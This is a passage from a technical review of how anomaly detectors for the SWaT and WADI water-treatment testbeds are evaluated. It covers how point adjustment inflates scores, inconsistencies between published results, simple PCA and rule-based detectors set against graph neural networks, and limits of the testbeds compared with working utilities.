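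$$\text{VUS} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\text{AUC}(\ell)$$

VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve, and VUS-PR uses the precision-recall curve.

The buffer after an attack suits SWaT because the plant can take up to two hours to recover. *SoK* argues that an alarm that continues during recovery differs from a false alarm in normal operation. The buffer before an attack is harder to justify, because there is nothing to detect yet.

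*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (2023) describes VUS as free of parameters, but someone still has to choose the widest buffer, and this affects the score. According to *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a wider buffer can raise VUS by chance alone, because more steps then count as partly anomalous. The paper borrows a correction from the study of clustering, which subtracts the score $E$ that a random detector would be expected to get:

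$$V_{\text{adj}} = \frac{V - E}{V_{\max} - E}$$

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested such measures on series from other fields and found that a random score typically had a VUS-ROC of 0.60. On such a series, a detector with a VUS-ROC of 0.80 would have an adjusted score of (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

VUS also doesn't show whether the detector has a usable threshold. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GDN's fixed threshold flagged about 80% of SWaT's normal steps, which neither VUS nor ROC-AUC would show.

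### How point adjustment rewards random flags

Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018 for monitoring web applications. It credits a detector with catching a whole attack if the detector flags any time step in it, but counts false alarms as usual.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, and 1,200 of them (12%) belong to 20 attacks of 60 steps each. At one step every ten seconds, each attack lasts ten minutes. A detector ignores the readings and flags 5% of the steps at random. On average it flags 60 attack steps and 440 normal ones, so its precision is 60/500 = 0.12 and its recall is 60/1,200 = 0.05:

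$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.12 \times 0.05}{0.12 + 0.05} = 0.07$$

The chance that it misses all 60 steps of an attack is $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%, so it hits 95.4% of the attacks. Point adjustment turns its 60 correct steps into about 1,145, while the 440 false ones remain. Precision rises to 1,145/1,585 = 0.72 and recall to 0.954:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.72 \times 0.954}{0.72 + 0.954} = 0.82$$

The adjusted score also depends on the sampling rate. At one reading per second, each ten-minute attack has 600 steps, so randomly flagging just 0.5% of steps would still hit 95% of the attacks. This low rate would produce far fewer false alarms, so the adjusted F1 would be 0.96.

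Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that this happens on the real recordings. A random anomaly score reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, while DyGraphAD, the best of the ten detectors that Chen, Feng and Wirjanto compared, scored 0.92 and 0.85.

Kim and colleagues found that the random score had an F1 of 0.216 on SWaT and 0.109 on WADI without adjustment. Reaching these values takes no skill, because flagging every time step does about as well. If attacks fill a share $p$ of the recording, flagging every step gives a precision of $p$, a recall of 1 and an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.22 for SWaT and 0.11 for WADI. Any detector can reach at least this F1 if its threshold is chosen to maximize F1.

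Kim and colleagues also found that, without point adjustment, an untrained model performed about as well as existing detectors. Dropping the adjustment removes one source of inflated scores, but a respectable F1 still doesn't prove that a model has learned anything useful. Point adjustment is still used despite their criticism, and *DARTs*, from December 2025, reports only point-adjusted results.

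### The same detectors scored both ways

Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, scored ten detectors on SWaT with and without point adjustment. Their own detector, SRLR, recovers parts of the PLCs' control logic as formulas and raises an alarm when the plant departs from them. Five of the ten show how much the ranking changes:

| Detector | F1 | Rank | Adjusted F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
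| SRLR | 0.83 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | 10 |
| RNN | 0.70 | 6 | 0.90 | 2 |
| USAD | 0.68 | 9 | 0.85 | 8 |
| DAGMM | 0.22 | 10 | 0.85 | 9 |

DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with an estimate of how common each kind of reading is, had a precision of 12% and a recall of 99.99% without adjustment. It flagged nearly everything, and its F1 was the lowest for SWaT. With adjustment and a new threshold, it scored almost the same as USAD.

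After adjustment, OmniAnomaly fell from third place to last, and its recall rose only from 61% to 67%. The ten-hour attack makes up about 64% of the attack time, so if OmniAnomaly detected that attack, the others it detected account for only about 3% of the attack time. The adjusted result is informative here because the unadjusted F1 of 0.75 does not show this.

### Is one alarm enough?

The main argument for point adjustment is that a single alarm may be all an operator needs. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains the method this way, and *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) uses it because it fits how companies monitor their systems in real time. Once someone is investigating an attack, it matters little whether the detector flags every later step, so an F1 of 0.22 is too low for Detector B in the earlier example.

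This justifies giving full credit for finding an attack, but it does not justify the rise in precision. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a comparison of evaluation measures, points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. It recommends the composite F-score when one warning per attack is enough. Other researchers have kept point adjustment but restricted it. These are the scores that the random flags from the worked example would get:

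| Scoring method | F1 of the random flags |
|---|---|
| Point-wise | 0.07 |
| Point adjustment | 0.82 |
| Point adjustment only if an alarm comes within the first six steps | 0.32 |
| Point adjustment only if 20% of the attack is flagged | 0.07 |
| Composite F-score | 0.21 |
| Each attack counted once, however long | 0.08 |

The six-step limit is an example of the delay limit in *TimeSeriesBench*, which gives no credit for an attack if the alarm comes too late. The 20% rule is a version of PA%K, proposed by Kim and colleagues. Under this rule, a 60-step attack would need 12 flagged steps, and random flagging would mark only three on average. However, the rule could reject a brief but correct alarm that an operator would have acted on.

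*TimeSeriesBench* proposes counting each attack as a single event. This prevents one long attack from outweighing many false alarms in the score, but it gives a ten-hour attack the same weight as a two-minute one.

One alarm is also enough only if the operator takes it seriously. The random detector would raise about 420 separate false alarms in 24 hours of normal operation, or one every three and a half minutes. No operator could investigate them all or distinguish them from the alarms raised during the 19 attacks the detector happened to hit.

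### Two scores for one detector

The LSTM-VAE has an F1 of 0.25 on WADI in one paper and 67.5%, or 0.675, in another:

| | Deng and Hooi | Chen, Feng and Wirjanto |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Threshold | Highest score in normal validation data | Best F1 on the attack recording |
| Point adjustment | No | Yes |
| Sampling | Ten-second median | Ten-second median |

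Point adjustment alone cannot explain the difference between the two results. It raises recall by counting a whole attack as detected when the detector found only part of it, but it cannot create false alarms. The precision and recall figures imply about 2 falsely flagged time steps for every 100 attack steps in Deng and Hooi's result and about 9 in Chen, Feng and Wirjanto's. The second detector must therefore have used a lower threshold or produced different scores.

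In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, point adjustment raised the LSTM-VAE's F1 on WADI from 0.227 to 0.380, a gain of 0.15. The gap between the two papers is larger, at 0.43. Point adjustment probably explains part of it, and the choice of threshold another part. Chen, Feng and Wirjanto also tried each older detector with and without rescaling its anomaly scores and reported the better result.

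Both papers include some results from earlier work without marking which ones, so the two rows may not describe the same trained model. To separate the causes, someone would have to train one LSTM-VAE and score it under both sets of rules.

The difference also affects comparisons with other detectors. On WADI, GDN scores 0.32 higher than the LSTM-VAE in Deng and Hooi's table but only 0.04 higher in Chen, Feng and Wirjanto's. Comparing GDN's score from the first table (0.57) with the LSTM-VAE's from the second (0.68) would make the LSTM-VAE look better.

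Bommireddy and colleagues put SWaT results from three protocols into one table, but they label the protocols and warn against comparing the results directly. They state that they copied the older results exactly, yet they list F1 scores of 0.79 for PCA and 0.72 for the autoencoder. The table in Deng and Hooi's paper, which they cite for both, lists 0.23 for PCA and 0.61 for the autoencoder.

### Other choices that change the score

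Like many others, Zhou and colleagues tried every possible threshold and reported the best F1 score. An operator without labelled attacks could not choose a threshold this way.

*A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* found that almost no SWaT paper stated which version of the dataset it used, although most descriptions fit the first. Omitting the version would matter more for WADI, whose two versions differ more than SWaT's. *Cluster-Aware Causal Mixer for Online Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) is an exception, since it names the 2017 version.

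Like that paper, Nijsse and colleagues keep one time step every five seconds instead of every ten. This doubles the number of steps in each attack, which gives a detector twice as many chances to earn full credit under point adjustment.

*GT-PSSM* drops two SWaT variables because they drift, and *Cluster-Aware Causal Mixer* sets two to zero for a similar reason. The pump P201 is one of the two in both papers, but the other variable differs. Dropping or zeroing these variables reduces false alarms from drift, but choosing them requires looking at the test recording, which an operator could not do in advance.

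Removing variables can also remove evidence of an attack. Nijsse and colleagues leave out all of SWaT's chemical analysers, including AIT504, the target of one of the attacks, so their detector can find that attack only through its effects on other variables. *DARTs*, by contrast, lists 55 variables for SWaT, four more than the recording contains.

**Training and test data.** *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) pools SWaT's normal and attack files for some of its detectors, then divides the readings into training, validation and test sets. These detectors train only on normal readings, some of which come from the attack period. If the division is random, about nine in ten test readings were recorded immediately before or after a training reading. Such a test barely measures how well a detector works when the plant later changes.

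*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) trains a detector on 13,500 attack readings and 16,500 normal ones from SWaT, then tests it on WADI. The paper lists 162,824 attack readings for WADI, about 16 times as many as the recording has. That number is very close to the count of normal readings in WADI's attack file, so the attack and normal labels may have been swapped.

**Number of runs.** Lyu tested what happens when someone runs a random detector many times and reports only the best result. The test used 250 series with one anomaly each and asked how often the random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score:

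| Measure | One run | Best of 41 runs |
|---|---|---|
| VUS-ROC | 4% of series | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 8% |

When the data contain one short anomaly, the ROC-AUC of a random score varies widely between runs, so the best of many runs can be high by chance. The area under the precision-recall curve stays close to the share of anomalous time steps, so picking the best run raises it little. Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI, and the variation should be smaller there because both contain many attacks. The result is still a reason to distrust a single score when the number of runs behind it is unknown.

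### What a result has to state

Anyone could have recalculated each LSTM-VAE result under the other paper's rules if both papers had published the model's anomaly score for every time step. A paper that doesn't publish these scores has to state the dataset version, the sampling interval, any variables it removed, and which recordings it used for training, validation and testing. It also has to explain how it set the threshold, whether it used attack labels to do so, how many runs it did, and how much the results varied between them.

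A list of the attacks with the time of the first alarm in each would let readers calculate segment recall and delay, and check whether SWaT's ten-hour attack accounts for most of the score. The number of separate false alarms per day would show how much extra work the detector makes for its operators. A paper that reports an adjusted F1 should also give the unadjusted F1 and the score that random flags get under the same rules. On WADI, a random score gets an adjusted F1 of 0.965, so a detector with an adjusted F1 of 0.85 does worse than random by that measure.

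## Comparisons of deep, graph and simpler detectors

A complex detector is justified only if it finds more attacks than a simple one on the same data and under the same scoring rules. Many published tables cannot show this because they only collect scores from earlier papers. *ASTRO* (2026), for example, introduces a graph model that tunes its threshold by reinforcement learning. It compares the model's F1 scores of 0.99 on SWaT and 0.79 on WADI with published results, the best of which on WADI is 0.65. The gap could come from the model, the choice of variables, the data preparation or the threshold.

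*Ti-iLSTM* compares its F1 of 0.98 on SWaT with another detector's published score of 0.88. Its detector trained on labelled attacks and used ten variables and ten-second windows, while the other used all 51 variables and 120-second windows. Lee and colleagues are more cautious about their multi-graph model, which receives knowledge of the plant's stages that its competitors lack. They do not claim that it would outperform them under identical assumptions.

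Controlled tests are rarer. Bello and colleagues, Sarfraz and colleagues, and Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, each ran the competing detectors themselves. Shi and colleagues applied one scoring formula to stored residuals, which controls the scoring but not the training:

| Test | Detectors | Who trained them | Threshold | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | Three graph models, one without a graph | The same team | Best F1 on validation data that include attacks | SWaT |
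| Sarfraz and colleagues | Simple methods and seven published detectors | The same team, except GDN on one version of WADI | Best F1 on the test data | SWaT, WADI |
| Wolsing and colleagues | GeCo and five others, none with a graph | The same team, using shared reimplementations | GeCo's settings chosen for each recording | SWaT, WADI |
| Shi and colleagues | GeCo, two graph models, two others | Various; stored residuals | None needed for ROC-AUC | SWaT, WADI |

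### Four models in one framework

GraGOD is an open-source framework that Bello and colleagues published in March 2026. It prepares the data, trains the models and scores them in the same way, with or without a graph. They compared GDN and MTAD-GAT with two simpler models: a GRU, which is a recurrent network without a graph, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines each variable's readings with its neighbours' along fixed links, without attention. These are the SWaT results:

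| Model | F1 | Range-based F1 | VUS-ROC | Precision | Range-based precision | Recall | Range-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| GDN | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GCN | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MTAD-GAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The GRU and GDN perform almost equally on every combined score. The high F1 values come largely from SWaT's ten-hour attack. Their range-based F1 scores, which weight attacks equally regardless of duration, are only 0.12 and 0.13.

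The two models would still behave differently in a control room, where the GRU would give operators many short false alarms and GDN hardly any. All of GDN's alarms fell inside attacks, but its range-based recall of 0.07 suggests that it found little beyond the long attack. The GRU covered more of the other attacks. Only 2% of the steps it flagged were false, but its range-based precision of 0.08 means that most of its separate alarms were probably false.

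MTAD-GAT has the highest VUS-ROC, a measure of ranking that needs no threshold, but it flagged no attack correctly. Bello and colleagues had chosen the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data, and the model's scores then shifted between validation and test. They tried two other ways of setting the threshold:

- Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups that are as distinct as possible, gave an F1 of 0.80 and a range-based F1 of 0.07.
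- A moving threshold, based on the mean and standard deviation of recent scores, gave 0.41 and 0.25.

The second has half the F1 of the first but more than three times the range-based F1. Changing the threshold rule therefore affected the scores far more here than choosing between GDN and the GRU.

### Does the right graph matter?

Bello and colleagues next kept the models and changed the graph. The plant graph is the fixed one they built from similar properties and shared stages. The statistical graph comes from the Meinshausen–Bühlmann method, which predicts each variable from all the others, penalises every variable it uses, and keeps links only to those that survive the penalty. They also tried links drawn at random:

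| Graph | GCN, VUS-ROC | GCN, VUS-PR | GDN, VUS-ROC | GDN, VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every variable linked to every other | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Plant graph | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Statistical graph | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random graph | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| GDN's learned graph | – | – | 0.85 | 0.73 |

GDN's VUS-ROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 whichever graph it used. Its attention can give unhelpful neighbours a low weight, so a poor graph does little harm. Random links did nearly as well as learned ones, so GDN's accuracy is weak evidence that its learned links are right.

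The GCN has no attention, and its VUS-ROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. With the statistical graph, it slightly outperformed GDN with any graph. Bello and colleagues conclude that an informative graph helps the GCN considerably. This is true of the statistical graph, but the GCN did better with random links than with the plant graph. Part of the gain over the fully connected graph may therefore come simply from having fewer links. The table gives one value for each combination, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

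The first test supposedly used fully connected graphs throughout, but GDN's scores there match the ones it gets with its learned graph. The version that nearly tied with the GRU therefore seems to be GDN as Deng and Hooi designed it.

Bello and colleagues also ran tests on twelve series of business data from a mobile internet provider, which do not come from a physical network. GDN's best VUS-ROC on these series was 0.67, which it reached with the random graph.

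### Lower prediction error, better detection?

All these models are trained to predict normal readings, in the hope that better predictions will make attacks stand out. Bello and colleagues tested whether better prediction improves detection in 200 tuning runs of the GCN, GDN and GRU on SWaT. They correlated each run's prediction error on normal validation data with its detection scores on validation data that included attacks. If better prediction meant better detection, the correlation would be strongly negative.

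The correlation between prediction error and detection performance was strongly negative only for the GCN, the weakest of the three models. For GDN and the GRU it was weak or positive, so runs with lower prediction error did not reliably detect attacks better. This is possibly because a weak model gains from learning the plant's basic behaviour, while further improvement mostly refines details unrelated to attacks. As with Inoue and colleagues' LSTM, an operator without recorded attacks could not safely choose a model by its prediction error on normal data.

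### The case for graphs as an aid to diagnosis

Bello and colleagues consider interpretation the more important advantage of graphs. They examined an attack on FIT401, a flow meter in SWaT's stage 4. When GDN used the plant graph, its largest error was at another flow meter, FIT601 in stage 6, but its strongest attention weights connected flow meters, including FIT401. With other graphs, its attention was spread over unrelated variables.

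This would direct an engineer to the right kind of sensor. However, the result is partly due to the model's design, because the plant graph links variables that measure similar things and GDN can attend only to linked variables. The GRU, which uses no graph, also ranked FIT401 among the variables with the largest errors.

Their second example is stronger. During a disturbance at the stage 5 pressure sensor PIT501, GDN's errors stayed at that sensor. The GRU's prediction also deteriorated for P203, a dosing pump in stage 2, which could mislead someone looking for the cause. A graph that limits which variables can affect a prediction should generally confine errors in this way. Two selected cases cannot establish how often it helps. Comparing the two models would require a count like the one Fung and colleagues made over 156 manipulations.

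### The 2024 challenge from simple methods

GraGOD's simplest model is still a neural network. Sarfraz and colleagues had gone further in 2024 and asked whether this task needs deep learning at all. Their best simple method was PCA, applied to one time step at a time. It finds the directions in which normal readings vary most, 30 of them for both SWaT and WADI, and rebuilds each new reading from those directions alone. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the reading minus the training average, and the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are the directions, the error is

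$$\mathbf{e}_t = \mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_t$$

Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe always depart from their averages in the ratio 4 to 3. PCA can then describe both with one direction, (0.8, 0.6). A departure of (4, 3) lies along that direction, so it has no error even if it is unusually large. PCA reconstructs a departure of (1, 0) as (0.64, 0.48), leaving an error of (0.36, −0.48). PCA can therefore detect a broken relationship between variables, provided the relationship is linear and shows within a single time step.

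Sarfraz and colleagues also scored each step by its distance from the nearest normal training step, and by the length of the vector of readings, which involves no learning. Their small neural baselines included one graph layer followed by an LSTM. None of these scores uses point adjustment:

| Method | SWaT F1 | SWaT range-based F1 | WADI F1, 127 variables | WADI F1, 112 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
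| PCA | 0.833 | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.655 |
| One graph layer and an LSTM | 0.829 | 0.532 | 0.439 | 0.596 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.385 | 0.347 | 0.571 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.425 | 0.340 | 0.511 |
| Nearest normal step | 0.782 | 0.372 | 0.281 | 0.568 |
| Length of the vector | 0.782 | 0.366 | 0.281 | 0.513 |
| USAD | 0.772 | 0.413 | 0.279 | 0.535 |

The first column is weak evidence about the methods, because a detector that finds only the ten-hour attack gets an F1 of 0.78, and four of the seven rows are within 0.02 of that. PCA's lead in range-based F1 and on both versions of WADI is better evidence.

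The comparison was not perfectly even, because Sarfraz and colleagues scaled the residuals in different ways and kept the best result for each method. With GDN's own scaling by median and interquartile range, GDN beats PCA on SWaT by 0.810 to 0.756. PCA wins in the other five combinations of scaling and recording for which they list both methods, so its advantage does not depend on a single choice of scaling. They also picked thresholds on the test data, which they disliked but did to match earlier papers. The area under the precision-recall curve does not depend on a threshold. By this measure, GDN is slightly ahead on SWaT (0.762 to 0.744), and PCA is ahead on WADI (0.570 to 0.519 with 112 variables and 0.476 to 0.304 with 127).

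They then trained a linear model to imitate each trained network's output and used it as the detector in the network's place. This changed GDN's F1 from 0.810 to 0.808 on SWaT and from 0.571 to 0.543 on the 112-variable WADI. TranAD's F1 on WADI rose from 0.511 to 0.572. The close match on SWaT is unsurprising because one attack supplies most of the score, but the WADI results suggest that the networks' nonlinear parts contributed little to detection there.

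The detectors' predictions also matched one another much more closely than they matched the labels. Newer models mostly found the same attacks as older ones and missed the same difficult ones. Sarfraz and colleagues concluded that the field needed better data as well as simpler baselines, and wanted researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark.

### What later tests have answered

Later tests support the result for PCA. On WADI, PCA also had a higher ROC-AUC than the autoencoder and USAD in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) ran PCA and OmniAnomaly 100 times on each of the 28 computers in the Server Machine Dataset, with identical thresholding. PCA did about as well as OmniAnomaly with point adjustment and could do better without it. The results varied widely between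 computers, so one run on one plant is weak evidence for ranking detectors. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports that a version of PCA performed best on the corrected TSB-AD benchmark.

It is still unclear whether newer graph models outperform PCA on WADI. Lee and colleagues' model averages an F1 of 0.65, well above PCA's 0.50 with 127 variables but about the same as its 0.655 with 112. As in the collected tables, these scores come from different tests, which weakens the comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared their graph model, GSLAD, directly with a linear forecaster, which scored slightly higher on WADI.

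*Graph-Spectral Flow Matching for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests separately whether a graph helps and whether a graph neural network helps. Its detector, GRASP, uses a graph, but its core network mixes information across time and variables without one. Replacing that core with a graph network or a transformer of the same width lowered every score on all four datasets. On SWAN, a set of space weather measurements, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.76 to 0.53 with the graph network. Giving GRASP a random graph also made it worse on SWAN and on a network traffic dataset, so the graph was useful there even though a graph network worked less well as the core.

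In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues ask whether effort should go into labels rather than larger models. They trained STAND, a small two-way LSTM, on labelled anomalies from the earlier part of each recording and tested it on the later part. STAND averaged 54.7 across five datasets and six measures, 39% above the average for detectors trained only on normal data. Weak detectors lower that average, so STAND's lead over the best of them is smaller. STAND processes each window in both directions, which suits a review of past data better than live monitoring, although Zhong and colleagues also tested a forward-only version. Most water plants, however, have few labelled attacks to train on.

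### Detectors built on process rules

An engineer who knows that the valve MV101 feeds the flow meter FIT101 can write a rule that the meter must show a flow whenever the valve is open. Such rules need no training, and when one is broken, the operator can see which relationship failed. But writing a complete set is slow. Wolsing and colleagues mention a group of experts from Singapore's water agency who worked for months on a model of SWaT without completing it.

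GeCo, their detector, derives the rules from normal data. It looks for one formula for each variable, which predicts the next value from the current one and up to three other variables $u$:

$$\hat{x}_{t} = a\,x_{t-1} + b_0 + \sum_{j} b_j\,u_{j,t-1}$$

A second type of formula multiplies the other variables instead of adding them. GeCo tries every combination, fits the constants by least squares, and keeps the formula with the smallest mean squared error. For the level in SWaT's first tank it found

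$$\widehat{\text{LIT101}}_t = 1.0\,\text{LIT101}_{t-1} + 0.192\,\text{FIT101}_{t-1} - 0.197\,\text{FIT201}_{t-1} + 0.009$$

FIT101 measures the inflow and FIT201 the outflow. The formula is a water balance, in which the level changes only when water enters or leaves. An engineer can check the formula against the size of the tank, which isn't possible with GDN's weights.

GeCo then adds up the errors over time, less an allowance $\delta$ for ordinary error:

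$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + |x_t-\hat{x}_t| - \delta\right)$$

The allowance is the mean training error plus one standard deviation, and the threshold is a multiple of the highest $C$ in training. Suppose the inflow reads 2.5 and the outflow zero, so the level should rise by 0.49 mm a second, but the sensor shows a rise of 1 mm. With an allowance of 0.2, $C$ grows by 0.31 a second and passes a threshold of 6 after 20 seconds, though no single error is large. GeCo detected a SWaT attack that raised the first tank's level reading by 1 mm a second. Inoue and colleagues' LSTM, which judged each second separately, had missed all the attacks with such slow changes.

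Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five detectors. SIMPLE combines four basic checks, TABOR models the sequence of operating states, Invariant mines true-or-false statements from the data, Seq2SeqNN is the sequence-to-sequence network from 2019, and PASAD models each variable separately:

| Detector | SWaT F1 | Attacks found, of 36 | False alarms | WADI F1 | Attacks found, of 14 | False alarms |
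|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.86 | 31 | 4 | 0.48 | 11 | 0 |
| SIMPLE | 0.78 | 27 | 18 | 0.50 | 9 | 8 |
| TABOR | 0.78 | 20 | 27 | 0.27 | 8 | 3 |
| Invariant | 0.81 | 31 | 182 | 0.35 | 6 | 2 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 0.18 | 27 | 36 | 0.21 | 9 | 7 |
| PASAD | 0.45 | 16 | 14 | 0.20 | 5 | 3 |

The attack counts are calculated from the published detection rates, although the paper's text gives six missed attacks on SWaT rather than five. A false alarm here is an unbroken alarm at least 60 seconds away from any attack. GeCo has the best combination of many detected attacks and few false alarms in the table on both plants, and SIMPLE's four checks clearly beat the neural network on SWaT. Some reimplementations performed worse than the originals, which makes GeCo look better by comparison. Invariant, for example, was originally reported to detect every WADI attack, but its reimplementation detected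 6 of 14.

Wolsing and colleagues also collected 63 hand-written SWaT rules from earlier publications, dropped duplicates and those with many false alarms, and ran the remaining 33 together. The rules found 19 of the 36 attacks with three false alarms. This is a weak benchmark for human expertise, because different people wrote the rules for different purposes, not as a complete set.

None of the five competitors uses a graph. Shi and colleagues' test comes closest to a comparison with GDN. In that test, GeCo had the highest ROC-AUC of the five detectors on SWaT and the second highest on WADI, well behind NSIBF.

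On WADI, GeCo found most of the attacks but flagged only 32% of the attack time. Training took 46.9 days on a machine running 128 parallel threads, compared with 15 hours for SWaT. The number of candidate formulas grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables, from 1.8 million for SWaT's 48 usable variables to 74 million for WADI's 122. Doubling WADI's variables would multiply the candidates by about 16, unless an engineer restricted the search to devices near one another.

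Choosing the settings is another difficulty. Wolsing and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold about 1.5 times the training maximum, and used 1.42 for SWaT and 1.32 for WADI, but 8.02 for HAI. Results on the two water plants change little over a wide range of settings, but an operator with no recorded attacks would still struggle to tell whether a new plant resembled SWaT or HAI.

GeCo seems fairly tolerant of imperfect training data. Adding two attacks to the training data lowered F1 by 0.01 on SWaT and 0.04 on WADI. Its alarms also appear understandable. Six practitioners each examined three SWaT attacks using GeCo's output and misread only one of the 18 cases, though only three of the six recognised a false alarm as false.

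### A benchmark across industries

Wolsing's 2026 dissertation describes research on industrial intrusion detection as fragmented, with methods built for particular protocols or industries. A sound comparison across many plants would help operators choose a type of model. Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026) attempted one in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, using five neural networks and six datasets. On SWaT, a convolutional autoencoder had the best F1, at 0.51, and two graph models scored 0.36 and 0.26. Gümüş et al. conclude that reconstruction models suit physical processes and graph models suit network traffic.

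The low scores that Gümüş and colleagues report for two graph models are not useful evidence against using such models on SWaT. The researchers took SWaT from a copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle and describe it as having 51 sensors and 26 actuators, when it has 51 variables in all. They split the data in time order and tested on the last 15%, which contains only some of the attacks. They also present another dataset as measurements from energy infrastructure, but the source they cite for it is a worldwide catalogue of cyber incidents, which has no plant readings.

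## What the detectors leave unprotected in working water systems

SWaT treats about 19 litres (five US gallons) of water a minute, or 7,200 gallons a day if it runs continuously. About two dozen American households use that much, at 300 gallons each. A working utility treats far more, and its wells, pumps and tanks may be many kilometres apart. Other differences between the testbeds and a utility matter more to a detector than size.

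### What the recordings leave out

SWaT's seven days of normal operation include one weekend and no change of season, and WADI's customers follow a preset demand pattern. Real customers use more water in a heatwave, and raw water changes after heavy rain. A model trained on one week in December has no examples of either.

A year of recording would help, but it would contain each season only once, and the utility would probably also repair pumps, recalibrate sensors and change its routines during that year. Much smaller changes on SWaT led four of Shi and colleagues' five detectors to flag most normal steps within days of the training period. Frequent retraining isn't always practical either. GeCo took 46.9 days to train on WADI, so training a new model every season would take about half of each season.

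The testbeds' historians also stored readings from nearly every device once a second. In a working system, readings from a distant well may travel over a radio or cellular link that sometimes fails, and the detector then needs a rule for handling the gap. Suppose a tank's level is rising by 0.5 mm a second when its link fails for two minutes. If the historian repeats the last value, the level seems to freeze and then jumps by 60 mm when the link recovers. If the software fills the gap with zeros, the tank seems to empty at once. Either could cause a false alarm. Ignoring the tank until the link recovers avoids these false alarms, but the detector can't find an attack there in the meantime. Scores on SWaT and WADI don't measure how well a detector handles such gaps.

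The attacks were also unusually easy to study. iTrust's researchers knew the plants, and the data historian kept recording while they interfered with sensors and actuators. They classified the attacks by the number of devices affected and the number of stages those devices belong to. No category covers an attack that cuts off the readings.

### Live exercises and other trials

iTrust has also let outside teams attack SWaT while the plant was running, so that researchers and companies could test their detection methods in real time. iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* describes the data from three of these exercises, but gives no results for the detectors.

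In 2017, iTrust saved three days of historian data. The 2019 exercise lasted four days and produced 136,805 rows of readings from 28 sensors. At one row per second, those rows would cover 38 hours, but the stated operating times total only 28 hours. A detector built for the 51 variables in the 2015 recording could not use these data without changes.

The 2020 data are more useful for testing. They cover 18 attack sessions of about four hours each and record the target, intent and outcome of the attacks, so researchers could score a detector separately on the attacks that succeeded. That is hard to do with the 2015 recording because many of its attacks had no visible effect. But the 2020 data include only about three hours of normal operation, which is very little to learn from, since SWaT's first tank alone took about five hours to fill from empty in 2015.

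The papers that introduced GDN, GeCo and LatAD all measured detection on recorded data, not in a working utility. Mishra and colleagues' test on a working blast furnace involved no water system and no attacks.

### Training on SWaT and testing on WADI

*Ti-iLSTM*, from May 2026, seems to show that a utility without labelled attacks can use a detector trained at another plant. Its small LSTM, trained on SWaT, reached an F1 of 0.957 on WADI without retraining.

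However, the study did not use iTrust's attack labels. The researchers made their own from three rules about SWaT's first tank:

- When the pump P101 is on, the level should change.
- When the valve MV101 is open, the flow meter behind it should show a flow.
- When an actuator changes state, the related sensor should respond.

The study labelled a time step as anomalous if it broke any of these three rules, with some tolerance for noise. The "attack" readings in its tables are therefore rule violations, which may not coincide with attacks. A tank whose inflow equals its outflow keeps a steady level while its pump runs, so the first rule can label normal operation as anomalous. An attack on the water quality sensor in stage 5 might break none of the rules, and its readings would then count as normal.

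The model learned to reproduce the rules, so its F1 score measures how closely it matches them. A short program that applied the same rules directly would score 1.0 on these labels. A learned model could still be useful if it detected problems that the rules miss, but any such detection would count as a false alarm under the study's labels.

The study also labels about 60% of its WADI samples as anomalous, far more than iTrust does. A detector that flagged every sample would therefore have an F1 of 0.75. The rules may fit WADI badly, or the researchers may have swapped the attack and normal labels, as the sample counts suggest. Either way, the score of 0.957 does not show how many of WADI's recorded attacks the model can find.

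The SWaT result, an F1 of 0.98, is also doubtful. The study lists 30,000 SWaT samples for training and reports test results for 29,991 sequences, which is exactly how many a ten-step window produces from 30,000 samples. The test may therefore have reused the training data.

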